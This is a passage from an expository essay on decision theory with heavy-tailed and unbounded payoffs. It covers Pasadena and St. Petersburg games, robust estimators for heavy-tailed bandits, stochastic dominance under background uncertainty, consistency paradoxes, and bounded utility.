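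Rejecting thresholds also causes problems. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas argue that any way of valuing gambles, including a tidied-up version of Smith's and Monton's view, must be timid, reckless or intransitive. A timid agent passes up an enormous increase in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning it. With Buffon's threshold, for instance, a 1 in 9,999 chance of winning 20,000 is worth about 2, while a 1 in 10,001 chance of winning a billion times as much is worth nothing. A reckless agent gives up a large sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one, as unrestricted expected value recommends.

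Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* describes rounding very low probabilities down to zero as a common way to avoid reckless choices, and the organization includes the method in a tool for charitable donors. As the title suggests, the defence rests on what people can know. Someone who distrusts an estimate of one in a billion has a reason to disregard it, but that reason doesn't apply to a coin game whose probabilities are exact. So rounding down may be sensible for donors without being a good way to value the Pasadena game.

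### Estimating averages from heavy-tailed rewards

Statisticians truncate for a different purpose. They assume that an expected value exists, and they truncate to keep a few extreme observations from distorting their estimate of it. This problem arises in multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and learns about each only from the rewards it receives. The agent's regret is the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best option.

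In a heavy-tailed bandit, the standard assumption is that a moment slightly above the first is finite. For some r above 0 and at most 1, and some finite u, every option's reward X satisfies

E[|X|¹⁺ʳ] ≤ u.

When r is 1, this condition requires a finite variance. A reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5 has infinite variance but meets the condition for any r below 0.5. The long-tailed prize, which exceeds x with probability 1/x, doesn't meet it for any r.

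The truncated mean is the average of the observed rewards, with 0 in place of any reward beyond a cut-off. In the version used by Feng, Parada and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry*, the cut-off for the s-th reward from an option is

(vs/L)^(1/(1+r)),

where v is the assumed bound on the moment and L grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With r = 0.5, v = 1 and L = 23, the cut-off is about 12 for the thousandth reward and 266 for the hundred-thousandth. Early on, a single huge reward could ruin the average, so the agent excludes more. Later it can afford to include larger rewards.

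The omitted rewards don't matter in the long run because their contribution to the expected value shrinks to zero as the cut-off B grows. If |X| is larger than B, then |X| is at most |X|¹⁺ʳ/Bʳ, so the rewards beyond B contribute at most u/Bʳ. If r were 0, this bound would be u for every B, and it wouldn't show that the contribution shrinks.

With the median-of-means estimator, the agent doesn't have to choose a cut-off. It divides its observations into equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. One enormous reward can distort only one block's average, and the estimate is badly wrong only if about half of the averages are. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) makes the number of blocks grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With two options and 100,000 rounds, its formula gives 282 blocks for each option. The agent can do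 this calculation without knowing r or u.

For both estimators, the error after n observations is, with high probability, at most a constant times n^(−r/(1+r)), ignoring logarithmic factors. When r is small, this bound shrinks very slowly as n grows.

| r | Observations needed to halve the error bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many |
| 0.5 | 8 times as many |
| 0.1 | 2,048 times as many |
| 0.01 | About 2.5 × 10³⁰ times as many |

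If the mean doesn't exist, the estimators still produce numbers, but these can depend entirely on the settings the agent chose. Truncating the St. Petersburg game at 1,000 gives an expected value of 9, and truncating it at a million gives 19. For the Aquila game, the median of 282 block averages will typically miss zero by tens with a thousand plays per block and by tens of thousands with a million, so more data makes the estimate worse. In the Pasadena game, the block averages become ever more likely to lie near ln 2 as the blocks grow, so their median also approaches ln 2, although the error bound doesn't apply.

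### What an agent can learn without knowing the tails

Most earlier bandit algorithms needed r and u as inputs. Genalti and Metelli show how much worse an agent does without them. Their algorithm tries every option in rotation for a set time, then commits to the one with the highest median-of-means estimate. If the variance is finite and the agent knows u, the best achievable worst-case regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, T. An agent that doesn't know u can achieve a rate of T^(2/3) while doing equally well, in terms of T, on easier problems. Over a million rounds, these rates give about 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

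The same algorithm can run without knowing r. For any fixed r above zero, its average regret per round goes to zero. But Genalti and Metelli also prove that no algorithm can guarantee the same rate of convergence for every r. For any number of rounds T, some r is so close to zero that the worst-case regret, measured relative to the scale of the rewards, is proportional to T. This is because an option with a poor record may still be the best one if it has a very large reward that is too rare to have appeared yet. If an option has no mean, regret is undefined, because it is calculated from differences between means.

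Feng and colleagues extend the truncated mean to several agents that choose at the same time and can't communicate. In one setting, each agent sees what the others did but receives its own separate reward. The agents test all the combinations of actions in an agreed order. When one of them has enough evidence that a combination is inferior, it plays a different action to signal to the others to drop that combination. Regret grows only with the logarithm of T, but it also includes the factor 1/Δ^(1/r), where Δ is the gap between the best combination and the others. For a gap of 0.1, this factor is 10 when r is 1 and ten billion when r is 0.1.

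These methods are harder to extend to sequential decisions, because each action affects later situations and errors caused by extreme outcomes build up in the value estimates. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) study tasks with a fixed number of steps, repeated over T episodes. Their agent skips losses above a threshold when it updates its estimates, and adds a correction for the bias this causes. They assume that E[|loss|^α] is finite for some α above 1 and at most 2, so α corresponds to 1 + r.

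If the agent knows how its actions lead from one situation to the next, regret grows at most like T^(1/α) when an adversary chooses the losses, and at most like log T when the losses come from fixed distributions. If the agent must learn those transitions, the proof also requires that the expected loss not become negative when the agent leaves out extreme values. Individual losses can still be negative, but this condition fixes the direction of the bias that leaving out extreme values introduces. The method for known transitions needs α and the size of the bound as inputs, and Genalti and Metelli note that such quantities are hard to infer from limited data.

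## Dominance reasoning: preferring what does at least as well throughout

The rules described so far all require an agent to add up payoffs, but the sum may not converge if the tails are heavy enough. An agent that reasons by dominance prefers one option to another only if the first does at least as well throughout. It can check this without adding up payoffs, so neither option needs to have an expected value.

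### Two kinds of dominance

One option statewise dominates another if it pays at least as much however the world turns out, and more in at least one case. Stochastic dominance ignores which payoff goes with which state and compares only probabilities. Option A stochastically dominates option B if

P(A ≥ x) ≥ P(B ≥ x) for every payoff level x,

and A's probability is strictly higher for at least one x.

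Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate the difference with a choice that depends on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails | Chance of at least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Ticket B | 1 | 3 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Ticket A pays less on tails, so it doesn't statewise dominate ticket B. But it is at least as likely as ticket B to pay at least any given amount, and more likely to pay at least 2 or at least 4. Suppose we swap ticket B's prizes, so that it pays 3 on heads and 1 on tails. It still has the same chance of paying each amount, but ticket A now pays more on both heads and tails. Anyone who accepts statewise dominance and thinks that only payoffs and their probabilities matter must therefore prefer ticket A to the original ticket B.

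### Where expected value gives no answer

In 2006, Colyvan proposed using dominance where expected value fails, which ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game. Statewise dominance gives this ranking only if the same coin tosses decide both games. With separate coins, Pasadena might pay 2 while Altadena pays −1. Stochastic dominance still ranks Altadena higher, because using a second coin doesn't change either game's probabilities.

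Neither kind of dominance can rank the Pasadena game against a sure payoff. The game usually pays less than a sure 100, but it has about one chance in 1,500 of paying more. Dominance can't even rank the game above a sure loss of a million, because the game has about one chance in 50 million of losing more. An agent guided only by dominance could therefore accept the sure loss instead of playing.

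Improving a single prize can stop dominance from ranking two games. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, compares a game that pays 1, 2, 4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with a game that pays twice as much on each outcome. The doubled game dominates. But if the first game's smallest prize rises from 1 to 100, it has a 51 per cent chance of paying at least 100, while the doubled game has a 1.6 per cent chance. The doubled game is still twice as likely to reach any level above 100, so neither dominates. Sempere would still choose the doubled game, but needs a further principle to justify this.

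On Wilkinson's first three test cases, stochastic dominance gives the same results as matching payoffs by rank. It can't rank a change in extinction risk either, because survival makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

### Dominance as the whole of rational choice

Most decision theorists accept stochastic dominance as a minimum requirement, although some reject it for unbounded payoffs because it leads to paradoxes there. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* proposes that it is the only requirement, so an option is permissible if and only if no available alternative stochastically dominates it.

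Under this rule, an agent choosing between a guaranteed 100, the St. Petersburg game and the Petrograd game may take the 100 or play Petrograd, but may not play St. Petersburg, which Petrograd dominates. The rule also works in some cases with infinite payoffs. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, there is a 45 per cent chance of an infinitely good outcome and a 45 per cent chance of an infinitely bad one. In the remaining cases, one option pays 10 and the other pays 11. Both expected values are undefined, but the option that pays 11 dominates.

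Taken alone, the dominance rule seems far too permissive. It allows someone to choose a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives over a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. Sempere calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with dominance, and uses dominance only as a backup. Tarsney answers that real choices involve a lot of other uncertainty, which makes the rule much stricter.

### How background uncertainty creates dominance

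Suppose someone cares about the total value in the world but doesn't know how much there will be apart from the effects of her choice. Tarsney calls this unknown amount the background payoff. He assumes that it is independent of her choice and that the payoff of her choice adds to it.

She can decline a bet or accept one that saves two lives or causes one death, each with probability 1/2. The bet doesn't dominate declining on its own, because it might do harm. But what matters to her is the chance that the final total reaches each level x:

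- If she wins, the bet lifts the total to x or above whenever the background is less than x by no more than 2.
- If she loses, the bet drags the total below x whenever the background is at x or less than 1 above it.

Winning and losing are equally likely, so the bet improves her chance of reaching x if the background is more likely to lie in the two units below x than in the one unit above. If this is true for every x, the bet dominates.

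For example, suppose the background has a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10. Its density is highest at zero and halves about every 7 units in both directions.

| Final total of at least | Chance if she declines | Chance if she bets |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| −10 | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The bet is ahead at every other level too. In general, with a Laplace background of scale s, a bet X dominates declining if

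E[e^(−X/s)] ≤ 1.

For this bet, the condition holds once s is above about 2.1.

A bell-curve background doesn't work, however wide it is, because its density falls proportionally faster the further out you go in the tails. With a standard deviation of 10, for example, the bet lowers her chance of getting at least any given amount below about −48. The background falls that low less than once in a million times, but even this prevents dominance.

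### The theorem and the noise it needs

Let X and Y be gambles with finite expected values. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) proved in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that E[X] > E[Y] if and only if there is some random amount Z, independent of both, such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z.

With enough background uncertainty of the right kind, an agent that respects dominance must choose the gamble with the higher expected value, even if it dislikes risk.

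The noise generally has to be unbounded. If it had a lowest possible value, a bet that could lose 10 could bring the total 10 below that value, so taking the bet couldn't dominate declining it. The noise also generally needs thick tails, meaning that E[e^(tZ)] is infinite for some t. This excludes the bell curve but allows distributions very close to it.

Consider a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, for an expected gain of $1. Pomatto and colleagues make it dominant with a background that is about 99 per cent bell curve and has an overall standard deviation of $3,525. A Laplace background can be much narrower. The condition above becomes

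½e^(−12/s) + ½e^(10/s) ≤ 1,

which holds once s is about 60, for a standard deviation of about $85. An appendix to *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* describes a single background, with a standard deviation of about $3,000, that works for any two gambles with payoffs between −$10 and $10 and expected values at least $1 apart.

The theorem doesn't cover the Pasadena game, which has no expected value. A Laplace background doesn't help rank the game against a sure payoff either, because the game's tails are heavier than the background's, so playing makes both extremely good and extremely bad totals more likely.

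### Which extreme gambles stay optional

Tarsney's rule stays permissive when an option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Suppose an option has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a separate probability p of saving many lives. The background follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of about 167, so it lies within 500 lives of zero 95 per cent of the time.

| Lives saved | Expected value favours it if p is above | It dominates doing nothing if p is above |
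|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |
| A trillion | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0030 |

The two rules nearly agree for the small prize. For the larger prizes, the required probability stays at about 0.003 regardless of size. Saving 2,000 lives already lifts the total above almost any level that is likely given the background, so a larger prize hardly improves the chance of reaching those levels.

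If the alternative is a certain gain, the required probability is roughly that gain divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. Tarsney thinks this width should be at least a billion lives for someone who cares about the whole universe. Such a person could choose to save 10 lives for certain rather than take a chance below about one in 100 million of saving any number of lives. This avoids setting an arbitrary probability below which outcomes are ignored, although the agent still has to estimate the width of the background.

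The St. Petersburg game also has a finite minimum price. With the background in the table, an agent must buy a ticket at any price up to about 7.7 and may refuse to pay more. Each doubling of the background's width raises this price by about 1.

### Should the background matter?

It seems odd that uncertainty about distant galaxies could determine whether someone must take a risk on Earth. Tarsney replies with the example of Methuselah, the only sentient being in the universe. It seems reasonable for Methuselah to choose either 100 more years of happy life for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 more years and otherwise none.

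Now suppose a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000. Methuselah's chance of a final total of at least 100 is 50 per cent if he takes the certain 100 years and 50.2 per cent if he gambles. Gambling also gives him a better chance of reaching every other level. The box means that taking the 100 years no longer guarantees him that total, which was the reason for choosing them.

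This is a good answer for anyone who cares about a single total, as Methuselah does. It is less convincing for someone who doesn't think nearby and distant good belong in one sum. Tarsney argues that even a person who cares only about her village faces background uncertainty that is large compared with most of her choices.

A harder problem is that the result depends on tails nobody can observe. Tarsney points out that giving any positive probability to a heavy-tailed distribution makes the overall distribution heavy-tailed. He also cites a cosmological model in which the probability density of a universe of volume V is proportional to V^(−5/3), so the expected volume is infinite. If average welfare could be positive or negative, independently of volume, expected total welfare is undefined. Uncertainty this heavy-tailed prevents an agent from ranking options by expected value but can help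 it rank them by dominance.

### When outcomes are incomparable

The usual definition of stochastic dominance can go wrong when some outcomes are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to others. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell gives the example of a writer choosing between two cafés. She can't rank good coffee against a quiet room, but she would much rather have either one than neither.

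| Outcome | Percolator | Quixote's |
|---|---|---|
| Good coffee and a quiet room | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Good coffee only | 0 | 1/3 |
| A quiet room only | 0 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 0 |

The Percolator and Quixote's each have a 2/3 chance of an outcome at least as good as coffee alone, and a 2/3 chance of one at least as good as a quiet room alone. The Percolator is more likely to provide both, so it dominates by the usual definition, even though it has a 1/3 chance of an outcome much worse than anything that could happen at Quixote's.

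One repair adds mixed standards, such as "at least coffee or at least quiet". Quixote's always meets this standard, while the Percolator meets it only two thirds of the time, so the Percolator no longer dominates. But the repair fails in some cases with a continuous range of outcomes. In Russell's example, someone cares infinitely more about love than money, and the amount of love in her life is random. Under the repaired test, leaving $100 on the ground is at least as good as picking it up.

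Russell's corrected definition is based on statewise dominance. Option A dominates option B if their outcomes can be paired, consistent with each option's probabilities, so that A's outcome is always at least as good as B's. For the two tickets above, 4 is paired with 3 and 2 with 1. No such pairing exists in the Percolator's favor, because "neither" would have to be paired with something better. When payoffs are ordinary numbers, as in the Pasadena game, all three definitions agree.

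Stochastic dominance also faces an objection when two lotteries' prizes are incomparable however a coin lands. Suppose one lottery gives a Pasadena ticket if a fair coin lands heads and 100 if it lands tails, and another gives 101 on heads and an Altadena ticket on tails. Dominance can't rank the two prizes for heads or the two for tails. But the second lottery stochastically dominates the first, because it offers the same chances of prizes that are each one unit better: 101 instead of 100, and an Altadena ticket instead of a Pasadena ticket. Some philosophers think an agent needn't prefer the second lottery, since it knows that it won't prefer that lottery's prize however the coin lands.

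Francis and Gustafsson reply that treating unrankable states as neutral leads to circular preferences. Their example works with the same prizes.

| | State 1 (1/3) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 101 | Pasadena | 100 |
| Lottery 2 | 100 | 101 | Pasadena |
| Lottery 3 | Pasadena | 100 | 101 |

An agent that ignores the unrankable states prefers lottery 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, even though all three offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

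Other philosophers question whether values can be incomparable at all. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) relies partly on negative dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. This principle, together with a weak principle about what is better for individuals and some modest assumptions, rules out many kinds of incomparability.

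Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance. They compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a lottery with an equal chance of a job paying $100,000 with 55 days or one paying $200,000 with 5 days. The lottery averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone could reasonably prefer the first job to the lottery without preferring it to either of the lottery's possible results. Lederman shows that negative dominance also conflicts with Independence, the principle that Wilkinson's rule violates, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options.

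### What an agent may do in a value gap

A value gap is different from a tie. If the Pasadena game and a guaranteed 100 were equally good, a guaranteed 101 would be better than the game, but dominance can't rank the game against 101 either. The usual principle for such gaps is that an agent may choose any option unless an available alternative is better.

| Options available | What the agent may choose |
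|---|---|
| Pasadena, 100 | Either |
| Pasadena, 100, 101 | Pasadena or 101 |
| Pasadena, Altadena, 100, 101 | Altadena or 101 |

A series of permissible choices can lead to a certain loss. An agent that has 101 units is permitted to swap them for a Pasadena ticket, then swap the ticket for 100 units. It can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up, but then what it is permitted to choose depends on its past choices as well as its present options.

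The agent gets little guidance when gaps are common. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers a similar permissive principle, the maximality rule, for cases of deep uncertainty. He argues that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and very hard to predict. Combined with the maximality rule, this claim conflicts with many of the priority rankings proposed by effective altruists, who look for ways to do the most good.

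## Inconsistent choices under unbounded utility, and bounded utility as a remedy

Meacham's Difference Minimizing Theory and Wilkinson's invariant values both respect stochastic dominance. But when payoffs have no upper limit, dominance conflicts with other principles that seem just as obvious, and an agent can end up paying for something it could have had free. One remedy is to limit how much any payoff can count.

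### Double or Nothing

Suppose someone holds a St. Petersburg ticket, which pays 2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. They can add a bet on a second fair coin, which doubles the prize if it lands heads and cancels it if it lands tails. Meacham calls the combined game Double or Nothing.

| Payoff | Probability in St. Petersburg | Probability in Double or Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
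| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The two games give the same chance of each payoff of 4 or more, but St. Petersburg has a half chance of 2 where Double or Nothing has a half chance of 0. St. Petersburg therefore stochastically dominates Double or Nothing, and its expected advantage is exactly 1 when payoffs are matched by rank. An agent that respects dominance must refuse the bet.

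This is strange, because the bet is fair for every prize the player could have. Someone who stakes a prize of 8, for example, has equal chances of 16 and 0, which average 8. A risk-neutral agent that knew its prize would be indifferent to the bet, whatever the prize was, yet it has to refuse the bet before the game starts.

Meacham accepts this result. He argues that replacing a payoff with an even chance of double or nothing leaves a gamble's value unchanged when done finitely many times, but not when done infinitely many times. This limit has good independent support. Suppose an agent replaces a sure 1 with a half chance of 2, then replaces the 2 with a half chance of 4, and so on. After twenty replacements, the agent has about one chance in a million of winning about a million. After infinitely many, it is certain to win nothing, which nobody thinks is as good as a sure 1.

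### Three games with the same odds

In 2009 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that stochastic equivalence, which treats gambles with the same payoffs and probabilities as equally good, leads to a contradiction under some plausible assumptions. Meacham's simplified version of their argument uses two more games. With the prizes used here, Double or Two pays twice the St. Petersburg prize if the second coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and Two or Double reverses these payoffs.

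Each new game has a 1/2 chance of paying 2, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, and so on, like the St. Petersburg game. But a player who holds both new games always gets 2 more than a player who holds two St. Petersburg tickets on the same tosses.

| First heads on toss | Two St. Petersburg tickets | Double or Two plus Two or Double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
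| 3 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 16 + 2 = 18 |

Write S for St. Petersburg, D for Double or Two, T for Two or Double, and D − S for the gamble that pays D's prize minus S's. The argument assumes four things about a rational agent:

1. It has no preference between gambles with the same payoffs and probabilities.
2. If it has no preference between two gambles, it has none between their difference and nothing.
3. If it has no preference between A and B, and none between B and C, it has none between A and C.
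4. It prefers a gamble that always pays at least some fixed amount more.

By the first assumption, the agent has no preference among D, S and T. By the second, it has none between D − S and nothing, or between S − T and nothing. The third implies that it has no preference between D − S and S − T. By the second again, it has no preference between (D − S) − (S − T) and nothing. But that gamble is D + T − 2S, which always pays 2, so the fourth assumption requires the agent to prefer it to nothing.

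Seidenfeld and his colleagues conclude that stochastic equivalence is false. Lauwers and Vallentyne agree, as does Smith, whose view of truncation already conflicts with the principle. Colyvan and Hájek only advise caution. Meacham keeps the principle and rejects the third assumption, because having no preference may reflect a value gap rather than a tie.

His example uses the gamble D − S, which wins 2ⁿ on heads and loses 2ⁿ − 2 on tails. His theory can't rank this gamble against getting nothing. The same is true of Double or Nothing minus St. Petersburg, which wins or loses 2ⁿ. If the third assumption were true, the agent would have no preference between these two gambles. Yet D − S is clearly better, because its wins are the same and each loss is smaller by 2. This is a convincing reply for anyone who accepts value gaps. Wilkinson's invariant values leave no gap here, but they violate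 the second assumption, because D and S rank as equal while D − S has a value of 1.

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, gives a version that Meacham's reply doesn't answer. Lottery W creates 2ⁿ happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each of their outcomes has one life fewer, so W dominates both. Suppose an extra coin toss links X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, and if it lands tails, these numbers are swapped.

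If X runs in one galaxy and Y in another, together they create 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives, exactly as many as two copies of W. Separability is the principle that adding the same gamble elsewhere to both options leaves their ranking unchanged. It implies that replacing the first W with X makes things worse, and that replacing the second with Y makes them worse again, yet the two replacements together leave the total unchanged. This argument doesn't need the third assumption. If only the number of happy lives matters, an agent that respects dominance must therefore violate Separability and sometimes let events in a distant galaxy affect what it does at home.

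### The Countable Sure-Thing Principle

Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle applies when an agent divides the possibilities into a finite number of cases. If option B is at least as good as option A in every case, B is at least as good overall, and if B is also better in one case, B is better overall. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) extend this principle to infinitely many cases, each with a positive probability, and call the result the Countable Sure-Thing Principle.

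Their example is Lin, who values money linearly and respects dominance, so she considers a St. Petersburg ticket better than any finite sum. She compares two tickets, A and B, for games with separate coins. If she learned that A had paid 16, or any other amount, she would prefer B, and if she learned what B had paid, she would prefer A. The principle then implies that each ticket is better than the other, so no ranking could satisfy it.

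The ticket is better than every finite sum, but the game always pays a finite amount, so anything worth more than every finite sum dominates the ticket. No sure prize could therefore be exactly as good as the ticket, and describing the ticket as infinitely valuable doesn't help.

Double or Nothing gives a simpler violation. Lin is indifferent to the extra bet given any particular prize, so the principle implies that the bet can't make her ticket worse, but dominance implies that it does.

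### Paying to avoid information

These preferences can lead Lin to carry out a plan that is certain to leave her worse off:

1. She holds ticket A. A stranger across town offers to swap it for ticket B and add $100. The return trip costs $50, so she would end up with B plus $50, which she prefers to A.
2. On the doorstep she learns that B has paid $16.
3. She now prefers A to the $116 on offer, so she keeps A and goes home $50 poorer.

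Any other result would have sent her home too. By staying in, she could have had the same ticket and kept the $50.

An agent that foresees its own change of mind would skip the trip, but Russell and Isaacs describe a second case for such an agent. A stranger will visit Lin, tell her what A has paid, and offer her B in exchange for A and $100. Lin knows that she will accept no matter what A has paid, and will end up with B minus $100. She would rather pay $50 to cancel the visit and keep A, even though she could keep A without paying anything by listening to the stranger and turning down the swap.

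Paying to stay ignorant conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that, under ideal conditions, free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer's prospects worse. If the bank called off both games after forty tosses, each ticket would be worth 40, and Lin's choices would fit the theorem. Learning A's prize would then be useful, because she could swap a prize of 32 or less for B and keep a prize of 64 or more.

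Some philosophers reply that rationality governs each choice separately and that Lin makes no mistake at any single step. Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence would also excuse someone who violates Savage's finite principle, which most decision theorists accept. Lin could instead choose a plan at the start and stick to it even if it later looks bad. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only that first choice.

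No real stranger could provide the prizes, so the stories are a test of consistency, not a practical danger. They are a fairly strong test because they don't depend on an unusual attitude to risk. But they don't show that every principle that holds in finite cases must also hold in infinite ones. The chain of double-or-nothing replacements that turns a sure 1 into nothing is a clear case where a principle fails to extend.

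### One game with two values

Unbounded losses make the conflict worse. Consider a game with these payoffs:

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 7 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −14 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 31 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −62 |

Each loss is twice the gain before it, and the next gain is 3 more than twice that loss. Suppose a risk-neutral agent can ask which pair of tosses (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on) contained the first heads. If the answer is 3–4, a gain of 7 is twice as likely as a loss of 14, so the game is worth 0, as it is after every other answer.

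Now suppose the agent asks whether the first heads came on toss 1, tosses 2–3, tosses 4–5 and so on. If the answer is tosses 2–3, a loss of 2 is twice as likely as a gain of 7, so the game is worth (−2 − 2 + 7)/3 = 1. Again, every answer gives the same value. If a ticket costs 0.5, the agent will refuse it after any answer to the first question and buy it after any answer to the second.

The contradiction requires only the weak principle that if every part of a gamble is exactly as good as a given sure amount, so is the whole gamble. Anyone whose utility has no limit in either direction can face a game like this. To avoid the contradiction, they must give up the principle for gambles divided into infinitely many parts, exclude gambles with infinitely many outcomes, or put a bound on utility.

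Goodsell defends unbounded utility by taking the first option. He shows that ordinary expected-value reasoning about finite gambles can be extended to infinite ones without violating stochastic dominance. This answers the charge that unbounded utility is incoherent in itself, but it doesn't prevent Lin's losses, so a defender has to say that a rational agent may sometimes behave as she does.

### How a bound restores consistency

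An agent can convert each payoff into a utility before averaging, using a function that flattens out for large gains and losses. The function doesn't always have to be bounded. Wilkinson suggests one based on the square root of a payoff's size for the Aquila game, but it doesn't flatten out quite enough. If losses keep their minus sign, gains up to 1,000 contribute about 1.4 to the expected utility, gains up to a million contribute about 2.9, and the contribution keeps growing as larger gains are included. With a cube root, gains contribute 1.27 in total and losses contribute −1.27, so the game's expected utility is 0.

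But larger prizes bring the problem back, as Menger pointed out. If a game pays 8ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, the cube root turns its prizes back into 2, 4, 8 and so on. Only a bounded function works for every possible gamble. A simple example is

u(v) = v / (|v| + k),

which rises with every increase in v but always stays between −1 and 1. The constant k sets the scale, since a payoff of k has a utility of exactly 1/2. The table gives the sure payoff that an agent with this function considers as good as each game.

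| Game | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg | 9.6 | 19.4 |
| Pasadena | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Aquila | 0 | 0 |
| Aquila with good futures 10 per cent more likely than bad ones | 1.9 | 62 |

The Countable Sure-Thing Principle holds again because every utility is between -1 and 1. The sum of probability times utility therefore converges absolutely, and grouping its terms differently doesn't change the total. So however the agent divides the possibilities into cases, a gamble's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of its expected utilities in those cases. If B's expected utility is at least as high as A's in every case, it is also at least as high overall.

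Bounded utility also removes the earlier puzzles. With k at 1,000, a half chance of 16 has slightly less utility than a sure 8, and a half chance of doubling any other prize also has less utility than keeping it. So the agent refuses double or nothing whether or not it knows its prize. If Lin had this utility function, she would swap a St. Petersburg ticket that had paid 8 for an unplayed one and keep a ticket that had paid 16, so learning the result would help her.

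A numerical bound on utility is sufficient but not necessary. Russell and Isaacs prove that preferences need only satisfy Limitedness, which rules out any endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. In their example, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She prefers any increase in her chance of the aquarium, however small, to any increase in her chance of the park. Her preferences can't be represented by giving each outcome a single number, but they satisfy Limitedness because there are only two levels above staying at home.

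### What a bound costs

An agent with bounded utility becomes almost indifferent between very large payoffs. With k at 1,000, going from 0 to 1 adds about 2,000 times as much utility as going from one billion to two billion. Vann McGee objected that a person with bounded utility should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, if those years start far enough in the future. Russell and Isaacs agree that this is weird. They also find nothing wrong with someone who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. Such a person would violate their principle, and they say they aren't sure what to think.

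The bound also makes large losses almost equally bad for the agent. An agent with k = 1,000 therefore prefers a 50% chance of losing a million to a sure loss of 10,000. Clipping rewards in training imposes a cruder bound with a similar effect.

The theory doesn't determine the scale, k. If k is 1,000, the agent would not give up a sure 10 for any prize with a chance below about 1 in 100. If k is a million, the limit is about 1 in 100,000. The last row of the table shows how much the choice of k matters for the far future, where the value of a slightly hopeful Aquila game rises from 1.9 to 62. The bound avoids the sudden jumps of a probability threshold, but someone still has to choose k. Russell and Isaacs point out that people's intuitions may be a poor guide, citing an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would to save 2,000.

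A bound on total value also makes choices depend on lives that nobody can affect. Suppose an agent with k = 1,000 can either create 100 happy lives for certain or toss a coin that yields either 220 or none. It chooses the sure 100 if there are no other lives, but switches to the coin toss if it learns that 10,000 happy people lived in ancient Egypt, because its utility function is closer to a straight line at that higher total.

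Russell describes how to avoid this by giving each part of the universe its own bounded utility and adding the results. But a distant galaxy could then become "saturated", so that no improvement there could make up for a large loss here. He still counts the consistency a bound brings as a real advantage, and concludes that every available view is strange.

Wilkinson raises a different objection. People who defend sensitivity to risk usually appeal to a person's own attitude to it, but this theory imposes one attitude on everyone to make difficult gambles manageable. He thinks it would be better to work out the right attitude from simple cases first. He also cites arguments that moral choices should be risk-neutral, including John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all follow the axioms of expected utility, and society never goes against what everyone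 prefers, then society must maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities.

An agent whose utility is a bounded function of total welfare can break the last of those conditions. Suppose 10,000 people can each have 1 unit of welfare for certain, or can let a single coin toss decide whether they all get 2.2 or all get nothing. If they are all risk-neutral, they all prefer the coin toss, which is worth 1.1 to each. With k at 1,000, the agent assigns a utility of 0.91 to the sure total of 10,000 and only 0.48 to the coin toss, so it chooses the sure total against everyone's preference.

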